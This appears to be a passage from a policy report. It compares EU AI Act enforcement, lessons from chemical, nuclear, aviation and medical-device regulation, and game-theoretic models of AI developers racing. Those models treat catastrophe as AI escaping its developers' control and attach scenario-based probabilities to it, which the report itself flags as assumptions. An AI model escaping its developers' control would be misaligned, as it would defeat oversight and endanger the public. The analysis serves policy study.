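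Outsiders can verify some of this in principle. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to test a model, and a confidential channel lets employees report violations. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments. The public, however, sees little of what companies submit. When the Commission said its rules had forced developers to hand over information, its spokesperson declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

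The office may also have too few people. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety, and AFP later counted about 125 staff in total. By comparison, one company, Anthropic, said in November that it was moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security work.

In May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos directly, while the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic and still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain gained access through voluntary cooperation. This reflects poorly on European law, although the comparison is slightly unfair because the Commission could not compel access until August. But even now, a developer can keep a model off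 the European market, and it is doubtful that the Commission could then demand to test it.

### Late launches in Europe

American companies have often launched AI products later in Europe than in the United States, but the best-known delays came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply. The table measures each delay from the first American launch.

| Product | European delay | Law or reason given |
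|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Nearly 4 months | Data protection: the Irish regulator said Google had not given it enough information |
| Meta AI assistant, 2023 | About 18 months, and then with fewer features | Mainly data protection, including a dispute over training on users' posts |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images, 2024 | Withheld from European developers under the model's licence | Unpredictable European regulation, with data protection the main dispute |
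| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone, 2024 | About 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator, 2024 | Nearly 12 weeks | OpenAI did not single out one law |

Apple's delay is the easiest to attribute. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to make the iPhone's operating system work with rivals' products, and Apple said this could compromise users' privacy and security. Macs were not subject to the same requirement, and European owners could use Apple Intelligence on them from the start if they set the language to American English. This supports Apple's claim that the Digital Markets Act caused the delay, but it does not show that the law forced Apple to delay.

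Data-protection law separately requires developers to have a legal basis for training on personal data, and a regulator can intervene if it doubts that they have one. These disputes concern privacy and would arise even without the AI Act, so Americans can learn little from them about the cost of incident reports or safety audits.

A late launch in the EU is not necessarily due to the AI Act. OpenAI, for example, also held Sora back in Britain and Switzerland, where the Act does not apply. Companies may have delayed some products because they expected the Act's duties, but this motive is hard to prove. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, and Europeans received it at the same time as everyone else. This was the first big launch after the duties began, and it suggests that they did not add much delay.

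American policy has also delayed European access. AFP reported in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* that the EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated for months before it could test Mythos, whose distribution abroad the US government had heavily restricted. Commerce's June directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in both Europe and the United States.

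### Whether the delays reach American laboratories

Every delay in the table was to a release in Europe. None of the companies had to stop using their models in the United States, where their researchers could keep building the next generation.

European rules could still slow American development indirectly, through lost revenue and the staff time that compliance takes. Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe and releases every product there three months late. If each product sells at a steady rate for one year, the developer would lose a twentieth of its revenue. A developer that can borrow or raise capital would probably not cut its research by the same proportion.

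A stricter reading of the Act could have a more direct effect. If developers had to satisfy the AI Office about containment from the start of pretraining, they might postpone risky training or tests, wherever these took place. So far the AI Office has only asked questions. Its strongest measure would be to remove a model from the European market, and the Act gives it no express power to stop a training run in California. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act could slow development much more because it covers internal use.

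### The charge that regulation weakened European AI

Critics point out that Europe has the strictest rules and only a minor role in frontier AI development. Many technology companies share Kaplan's complaint that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The complaint is more convincing for European start-ups than for large American companies, because a French or German start-up faces the rules in its first market, while an American company can launch and earn money at home before dealing with them.

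The AI Act cannot have created the gap, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, more than two years before the Act's duties on such models began. Older rules, especially data-protection law, could have contributed, and a later section considers the research on them. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and still has no independent company at the frontier, but it kept data-protection rules very close to the EU's, so its example cannot rule out those rules as a cause.

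A shortage of capital explains part of the gap. Mistral, the best-known European developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a large sum for Europe. California alone drew $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026. The shortage also predates the rules. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, sold itself to Google in 2014, four years before the EU's current data-protection regulation began to apply.

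Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, adds energy and market size to the list of causes. It found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters a great deal for data centres. A start-up also has to expand through many national markets with different languages and laws. Draghi blamed burdensome regulation as well. These causes reinforce one another, since investors pay less for a company that will find it hard to expand. The available evidence is not enough to determine how much of the gap each cause explains, but it does not support treating the AI Act as the main one.

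### The 2026 postponement

In September 2025 Virkkunen opposed delaying the Act but stressed that technical standards had to be ready (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). Two months later she was planning "targeted amendments" that would probably ease the burden on AI companies (Kroet, 2025, *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*). The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

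This is a real concession to critics of detailed regulation. The EU had set deadlines for duties that depended on unfinished standards, so companies would have had to prepare for requirements that nobody could yet explain.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on frontier models, and the Commission began enforcing them on schedule. Those duties depend less than the postponed ones on technical standards for each use of AI, and the Code of Practice had been available for a year. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent and gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. The Omnibus is therefore poor evidence that European governments think frontier safety rules are too burdensome.

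The EU also shelved a proposed law that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament want lawmakers to close this gap in the liability rules. Without such a law, a European business hacked by an AI agent has to rely on existing liability rules and may struggle to establish who is responsible.

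## What other industries show about self-regulation and approval rules

Rules for frontier AI in America and Europe are too new for anyone to have measured much of their effect. But economists have used decades of records from older industries to estimate whether self-regulation makes companies safer and how much approval rules slow new products. In the chemical industry, self-regulation did not measurably reduce pollution but may have prevented accidents. Lighter approval rules for medical devices led to many more new products, and injuries from the simplest devices also seem to have fallen.

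### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's trade association started the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes listed procedures each company should have but let it set its own pollution targets. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. For more than a decade the programme did not require outside checks of these grades, and in its first ten years the association expelled no member for poor performance. An AI developer's safety framework has much the same design, because the developer sets its own thresholds and largely judges whether it has met them.

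King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency. After weighting each chemical by its toxicity, it calculated whether each plant emitted more or less than expected for its size and products. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

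King and Lenox's data show no sign that the programme helped, and only weak evidence that it slowed its members' improvement. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years. Non-members began improving faster after 1990 while members continued at their old pace, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

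Companies also chose whether to join, so a simple comparison of members with non-members is unreliable. Companies that find pollution hard to cut may join to improve their image, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. Later researchers looked for reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might lead the company to join, but should not by itself change what its Louisiana plant emits. The method fails if the company transfers cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

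*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) applied this method to pollution, and *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar one to accidents. The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) measured the effect of this change on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) measured its effect on accidents.

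| Study | What it measured | Plants | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Effect of membership on pollution, 1988–2001 | 3,278 | Members' plants polluted 15.9% more than comparable plants | An earlier version found no significant average effect |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Effect of membership on accidents, 1988–2001 | 2,963 | 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69.3% | A different method gave only 0.66 fewer |
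| Vidovic and colleagues | Effect of certification on emissions, 1996–2010 | 821 | No detectable effect | Certification came after the law had caught up with much of the programme |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of certification on accidents, 1996–2010 | 1,136 | No significant effect | Accidents are rare, so a modest effect is hard to detect |

Emissions across all the plants fell by only about 4 per cent a year, so a rise of 15.9 per cent would cancel between three and four years of that progress. But the earlier version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, puts the likely change in pollution per employee between a 2 per cent reduction and a 12 per cent increase. The only finding common to both versions is that the programme did not noticeably reduce pollution.

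The accident results are more encouraging, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. The larger estimate implies that member plants would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants each year without the programme. The smaller estimate, based on comparing member plants with similar plants outside the programme, is a reduction of about 15 per cent from that level. Even that reduction would save an estimated $180 million a year.

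The difference probably arises because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, voluntary AI safeguards should work best against harms that are expensive for the developer, such as the theft of its model weights, and less well when strangers bear most of the damage, as they would if a criminal used a model to attack a hospital.

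The programme also helped its members in a way largely unrelated to emissions. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had a self-regulatory body. An industry can therefore gain from self-regulation even if it pollutes as much as before. This is a reason not to treat the AI companies' enthusiasm for an accord as evidence that it works.

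The certification results suggest that audits alone may not make AI safer, but one explanation for them applies less to AI. Quality Digest reported that only 25 per cent of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements by 2002, down from 87 per cent in 1988, which left less for certification to add. Federal AI law has hardly begun to catch up with the companies' frameworks, so an AI auditor would have more to find. The results count most against audits that only check whether a company follows its own procedures, like the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit. The chemical programme has no close equivalent to the bill's licensed verifiers, who would judge the safeguards themselves.

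### Why peer policing did better in nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The institute sends teams that include experienced staff from other operators to inspect each plant, and it grades what they find. The operators' chief executives hear the results in private, so a manager with a bad grade faces his peers. In a 1994 study cited by King and Lenox, Joseph Rees judged that the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

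His evidence is a detailed case study, not a statistical comparison. All the operators joined, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the institute caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this problem is typical of concentrated industries, where almost every company adopts a programme at once. An accord that all the leading AI developers signed would be just as hard to evaluate.

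Still, there are good reasons why peer policing should have worked better for reactors than for chemicals. After Three Mile Island, every operator had to expect that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all reactors. If damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own insurance, federal law requires every other operator to contribute to a common fund, with a maximum of more than $100 million for each reactor it owns. The operators also insure their plants through a mutual company, which requires membership of the institute and takes its grades into account, so a badly run plant costs its owner money even without an accident.

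The operators also had little reason to skimp on safety to compete, because for the institute's first two decades most were regional monopolies that could recover approved safety spending from their customers. The institute could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no such regulator to call on, and competition law restricted the penalties it could impose.

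Some of this carries over to frontier AI. The field has only a handful of developers, their engineers understand one another's work, and one company's accident can bring new rules for all of them. The Hugging Face attack also led Anthropic to search its own records, which is roughly what peer pressure should achieve. But AI developers compete fiercely, and a company that let a rival's engineers inspect its training methods would give away its most valuable secrets. They also have no common insurer, and no federal regulator can shut down a badly run laboratory under a published standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors permanently at every American nuclear plant. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would resemble these inspectors, but they would have no agency behind them that could order a stop.

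Congress could reproduce some of the nuclear industry's conditions without writing any technical standard. Suppose six AI developers each owed victims $10 billion whenever any one of the six caused a catastrophe. Each would have a strong financial reason to ask how the others contained their agents, and to report any developer that was careless. But it would be difficult to establish whose model had caused the harm, whereas the plant responsible for a reactor accident is seldom in doubt.

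Research on several industries points to similar conditions for effective self-regulation. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* concludes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. These programmes also have clear, impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum for revising the rules. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a study of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, suggests that most companies might comply voluntarily only if someone forces free riders to comply too.

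By these standards, the White House accord is better than Responsible Care was in its first decade, because it provides for outside auditors and regular meetings from the start. It is much weaker than the nuclear institute, because no regulator backs it.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation mixes self-regulation with government approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design, but it has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises the manufacturer's own employees to do many of the checks on its behalf. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a single faulty sensor on each plane.

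Boeing had extended this software during development to act at low speeds. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials responsible for training requirements about the change. As a result, the manuals did not mention the software. Boeing had money at stake because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the new model required simulator training.

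Flying became extremely safe during decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, so this single failure does not show that delegation is always a mistake. It does show what can go wrong when a regulator depends on a company that is hurrying to match a competitor, as Boeing was with Airbus.

AI developers are under similar pressure, and the Commerce Department's small testing centre relies on them even more heavily than the FAA relied on Boeing. Like the software on the 737 MAX, a model can also change after officials have examined it. A rule could require developers to report any substantial change and let officials reopen the review.

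The comparison is too favourable to AI in two respects. The FAA had detailed written standards for how aircraft systems may fail, so investigators could later identify where Boeing's safety assessment had gone wrong. AI evaluators have not agreed on which tests a frontier model must pass, so an employee certifying one on the government's behalf would have few agreed standards to apply. The FAA could also ground the whole fleet, and did so for 20 months, though it acted later than regulators in most other countries. Nobody can withdraw every copy of an AI model from use once its weights are public.

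### Medical devices under lighter approval rules

The best evidence on approval rules and the pace of innovation comes from medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts each type of device into one of three classes. Most Class III devices need approval based on clinical evidence. Class II devices usually have to be shown to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For most Class I devices, the company only has to register. In a survey of mostly young firms, companies spent an average of $75 million meeting the Class III requirements and $24 million meeting the Class II requirements.

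Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II and 56 that it moved from Class II to Class I. He compared each with similar devices that stayed in their class or moved only later. The groups had followed similar trends before the change, and companies found its timing hard to predict, so this method is much better than a simple before-and-after comparison.

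After a move from Class III to Class II, patents and new device submissions rose by between 140 and 337 per cent, depending on the measure and the comparison group. Later patents cited these patents more often, and investors valued them more highly, so companies were not just filing trivial variations. First-time entrants rose by 600 per cent, but only from about one company per decade for each device type to about seven. Moves from Class II to Class I increased patents less, and the increase was not statistically significant in Rogers' preferred comparison. Prices of outpatient procedures using these devices fell by 32 per cent.

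The timing of the changes suggests that the stricter rules had delayed both the sale of existing devices and the invention of new ones. Submissions jumped immediately, partly because companies had finished products and were waiting for an easier route to market. Patents rose gradually over several years, as they would if companies had started new research.

These effects would probably be smaller for frontier AI. The companies with the least experience of FDA approval increased their submissions by about 850 per cent, while the most experienced increased theirs by about 50 per cent. OpenAI and Google resemble the experienced group because they can afford lawyers and testers. Even 50 per cent is a large effect, but it comes from removing a requirement for clinical evidence, which is far more onerous than a 30-day review or a yearly audit.

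### When liability can replace approval

Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries after devices moved from Class III to Class II, although his preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations may have risen. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, yearly hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 per cent relative to comparable devices, and companies filed more patents that mentioned safety.

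His main explanation is liability. When the FDA clears or approves a device, the manufacturer can often use this as a defence if an injured patient sues. A Class I manufacturer has no such defence, so it has more to lose from a dangerous product. Two other findings support this. Safety improved more at large companies, which cannot easily escape a claim by going bankrupt. When the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015, after their makers had already lost the defence, safety did not change.

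In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler questioned the injury data in an earlier version of the study. The FDA's database took in more kinds of report during the 1990s, and it included manufacturers' reports only from 1996, around the time many devices moved to Class I. The small number of earlier reports is therefore a poor guide to what would have happened without deregulation. For instance, if reporting grew faster for the comparison devices, the deregulated ones would look safer than they were. Rogers replies in the current version that the 2015 result is evidence against this, because changes in reporting should have shown up then too. The injury finding is plausible but less secure than the one about patents.

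Devices that had long been in use tended to become safer after reclassification, while newer ones tended to become more dangerous. Rogers estimates that the effect on safety changed from harmful to beneficial when a technology was about 30 years old for moves to Class II and 63 years old for moves to Class I. These ages come from straight lines fitted to a limited number of device types, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the explanation for the pattern is convincing. Once doctors and engineers know how a device fails, they can write that knowledge into standards, and testing before sale is less likely to reveal new problems.

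Frontier AI is on the wrong side of this line, because companies have sold chatbots for only about four years and agents keep failing in new ways. Liability would also be harder to enforce, because harm from an AI model is harder to trace than harm from a failed hip implant. But the leading AI developers have a great deal to lose in court, and Rogers found the largest gains under that condition. His results therefore support replacing approval with liability for ordinary, traceable injuries from AI products, but offer little support for relying on liability against a catastrophe that could cost more than the developer is worth.

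They also suggest that legislators should be careful about giving companies legal protection in return for compliance, as the first version of California's SB 813 would have done. If approval or certification blocks lawsuits, a company may take less care than it would with no approval at all.

### Drugs, and the wait for the first of a kind

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's downsides in 1973. He used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict how many there would have been without the law. He estimated that the law cut the number of new drugs from about 40 a year to about 16, and he found little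 evidence that the missing drugs were the ineffective ones.

Critics answered that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Companies may have already made the easiest discoveries, and the thalidomide disaster would have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious under any law. Later researchers found a smaller decline in Britain, where the rules were looser. The law therefore probably caused only part of the US decline. Other changes can also affect AI releases around the time a rule takes effect, so before-and-after comparisons may misstate the rule's effect.

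His critics also point out that approval can increase demand, because doctors and patients trust a drug that an agency has tested. A count of new drugs misses this benefit. Banks and hospitals might likewise adopt a reviewed AI model sooner, which would offset some of the revenue the developer lost while waiting for review.

The cost of approval also depends on how the agency works. Companies that were first to bring a new kind of high-risk medical device to the FDA have waited about seven months longer for approval than later companies. By a rough calculation, this delay adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing such a device to market. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it became much shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines.

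This matters for AI because every frontier release is in some sense the first of its kind. A reviewer without settled criteria would probably take longest on the most advanced models. The secrecy of the White House's August framework is therefore a problem for speed as well as fairness. Published tests would shorten reviews, but someone has to develop them first, and AI models change faster than devices do.

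### Size thresholds and small producers

Many AI bills exempt smaller companies, which may discourage companies just below the threshold from growing. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen tested this in France, where many labour rules begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees. Using administrative records, they found that companies just below the threshold were noticeably less likely to innovate, and that their innovation rose less when demand for their products grew. They estimated that the rules reduced innovation in the whole economy by between 5 and 6 per cent, mostly by discouraging small improvements rather than breakthroughs. The evidence that companies near the threshold behave differently is strong, but the estimate for the whole economy depends on the researchers' model.

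The French result matters more for a growing competitor than for OpenAI, which will not shrink to escape a law that starts at $500 million in revenue. A growing company might put off a large training run or seek a buyer just before new duties applied. Gradual tiers like those in the FRONTIER Act reduce this incentive because each step adds only some of the duties.

European privacy law shows how a rule can affect very small producers. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied about 4 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the EU's data-protection regulation caused about a third of them to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Many of the lost apps had few users, but some of those that never appeared might have become successful. The study's main weakness is that it had no unaffected group for comparison, because the regulation affected the whole market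 at once, so other changes to the store may have contributed to these declines.

The app study makes it more plausible that Europe's older rules held back its software start-ups. It provides little evidence about companies that spend billions of dollars on a single model, because a compliance cost that would make a hobbyist abandon an app is trivial for them. The study would be much more relevant to an AI law that covered every company that adapts a model for its own customers.

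### Products that help to build their successors

All these estimates count finished products, patents or injuries in industries where one product does little to speed up the design of the next. Chemists can keep working on one drug while another waits a year for approval. The evidence from drugs and devices would therefore understate how much a rule would slow AI development if it kept developers from using new models in their own research. It would probably overstate the slowdown from a rule that applied only to public release.

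Drug law also offers a precedent for regulating how a product is used before its release. Companies have to notify the FDA before they test a new drug on people, and they can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. This lets officials stop a dangerous trial without letting them delay a safe one by doing nothing. The same procedure could apply before a developer lets a new model write code for its successor. But the FDA can compare a proposed trial with thousands of earlier ones, while an AI agency would have very few earlier cases to learn from.

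## What economic models say about competing developers and common rules

The evidence from chemicals, drugs and devices does not cover the race between developers, which AI companies cite as the reason none of them can slow down alone. Economists have modelled such races, but the estimated effect of a rule binding every developer depends heavily on the assumptions. In some models a common rule prevents most of the danger, while in others regulation can leave developers and society worse off.

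### Why rivals go faster than they would together

Suppose two equally advanced developers will each be worth $100 billion if no catastrophe occurs, and one will also win a $300 billion prize for leading the market. Each has an even chance of winning the prize, so each expects to be worth $250 billion if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe caused by either would wipe out both.

If one developer finishes a month later, the wait costs it about $0.6 billion at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. It also gives the rival a head start, which might lower the developer's chance of winning the prize from 50 to 48.1 per cent and cost it another $5.6 billion. In return, the extra month of safety research makes a catastrophe less likely. If a month's delay by both developers would raise the chance of survival by 3 per cent, for example from 50 to 51.5 per cent, a delay by one would achieve only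 half of that, because the rival's models would stay as dangerous as before. This smaller increase is worth about $3.8 billion to the developer, less than the $6.2 billion it would lose, so it does not wait, and the rival decides the same for the same reasons.

Both developers race, although each would be almost $7 billion better off if both waited. Neither would then get a head start, and each would lose $0.6 billion but gain $7.5 billion.

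The example follows Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, who derives a general condition. Let V be the value of a month, meaning the percentage by which a month's delay by every developer raises the chance of survival. V shrinks as developers slow down, because the easiest gains in safety come first. The developers stop slowing down at these points:

- acting together: V = r
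- acting alone: V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, N is the number of developers, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. Nr replaces r because a developer acting alone gets only one Nth of the safety benefit from its own delay. The last term is the prize it risks losing to rivals, which disappears when all developers slow down together because one of them will win the prize anyway.

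In the example, r is 0.25 per cent, κ is 7.5 per cent and π is 300/500, or 0.6. The two developers acting together would accept any month of delay worth more than 0.25 per cent, while each acting alone would require 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 per cent. Under Gan's estimates of how the danger changes over time, two competing developers would take about 28 months to get through the most dangerous stretch of development, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

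### Gan's estimate of 18 months against 69

Gan's main case has three developers. It begins with the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Several numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which this period takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that each developer uses half its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and the rest to serve customers. In the model, total computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers decide.

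Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two-thirds. But delay also means the world spends longer living with dangerous AI models that already exist.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
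| Three developers, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Four competing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 69 months is the model's result, but the 18 months is an assumption that Gan used to calculate how strongly the market must reward a head start to explain that speed. A year's lead would have to multiply a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5, which seems plausible, though no independent evidence supports it.

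That result needs some caution. A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a halt, and developers still finish only because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. It is hard to see who would pay for so many chips while models barely improved. The version that caps the delay at 12 months is closer to what Congress might enact, and it removes 28 of the 75 percentage points of risk.

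The 75 per cent is also a judgement from a scenario, far above the median of 5 to 10 per cent that Gan reports from surveys of AI researchers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent. If the chance is below roughly 12 per cent, the model can no longer explain the assumed speed as a race for the prize, because discounting and the shared risk alone would make developers go faster than that. Developers acting together would still want to slow down somewhat, since even at a 5 per cent chance they gain 0.31 per cent from a month's delay, slightly more than the 0.25 per cent they lose.

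In the main case, the prize for arriving first explains most of the racing. Three developers acting alone will delay only if a month of delay is worth at least 8.3 per cent, and discounting and the shared risk account for only 0.75 percentage points of that threshold. But the prize and the shared risk reinforce each other. Removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, while removing it after the shared risk closes 39 per cent.

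Liability might address the other cause. If each developer had to pay for its rivals' losses as well as its own, it would take into account all the danger it created. In Gan's model, developers that did this but still competed for the prize would use 3.1 per cent of their computing power for research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33 per cent. The period would last about 37 months by Gan's formula. This is an ideal case, because a developer destroyed in a catastrophe could not pay for the losses.

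### More developers, open publication and pledges

Adding competitors makes each developer less willing to wait. The value a developer requires from a month of delay rises from 5.0 per cent with two developers to 8.3 per cent with three and 10.6 per cent with four. Gan's baseline assumes that the total danger stays the same as developers are added. If each newcomer adds to the danger, individual developers may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

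Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. These results weaken a common objection to regulation, because if compliance costs drive out small developers, the race would probably slow down, although customers may pay higher prices.

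In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have to take into account the full danger of its own research because everyone else would build on it right away. Developers would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave much out, and publication also helps foreign rivals. Gan defines the danger as AI escaping its developers' control, so his model omits the help that published findings would give criminals.

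A pledge by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts research to the 0.06 per cent that the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement a common rule would bring. If all three made an unenforceable pledge, each would gain by breaking it.

### Why audits leave the incentive to race unchanged

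Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which calls for audits but does not limit the speed of development. In the model, developers race because of the number of rivals, the discount rate and the reward for arriving first. Audits change none of these, but they can still lower the risk by making developers do more safety work or do it better.

Developers then offset part of the gain by going faster. Better safeguards reduce the remaining danger, so another month of delay achieves less, and each developer speeds up until a month of delay is again worth 8.3 per cent. If safety research became a quarter more productive and developers kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent.

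Even if audits made every developer use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, competing developers would put all the rest into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 per cent.

The first of these results is still a 21-point fall, which is a strong argument for audits. Audits could also slow the race if failing one delayed a developer, because a careless developer would then lose part of its lead. Neither the accord nor the FRONTIER Act would let an auditor delay a release.

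### Whether developers can react to each other

The best-known older model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

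In a simple example, two teams don't know their capabilities, μ = 1, and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If both choose full safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the winner's AI is certain to work. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 per cent of the time and succeeds in 90 per cent of those cases, so its overall chance of success rises to 53.6 per cent. Its rival responds by cutting safety too, and both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team's chance of success has fallen to 25 per cent.

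In general, equilibrium safety is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster in the example is 80 per cent. With two teams that value a rival's success half as much as their own, it is zero. Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities makes disaster more likely. When each of the two teams knows its own capability and its rival's, the chance of disaster in the example rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because close rivals take more risks.

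This would count against laws that make developers disclose how capable their internal models are. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that openness helps. In their model two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other, while safety research advances steadily. Danger arises only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race ahead:

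- If the danger is low, firms race.
- If it is intermediate, both racing and a safe shared pace are stable, because each firm does what it expects of the other.
- If it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

The intermediate range of danger runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible capability research, α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β is the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 1 in the model's units. If safety research moves nearly as fast as capability research, at g = 0.9, the range falls to between 0.1 and 0.2, which means that much smaller dangers are enough to make firms hold back.

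A shared pace is harder to keep when firms can hide new AI models, because one firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. In the intermediate range, cooperation can then last only if firms reveal new models quickly enough. Real developers watch each other's releases and respond within months, so this economic model describes them better than one in which each firm chooses its safety level once. Its results therefore support requiring developers to disclose internal AI models.

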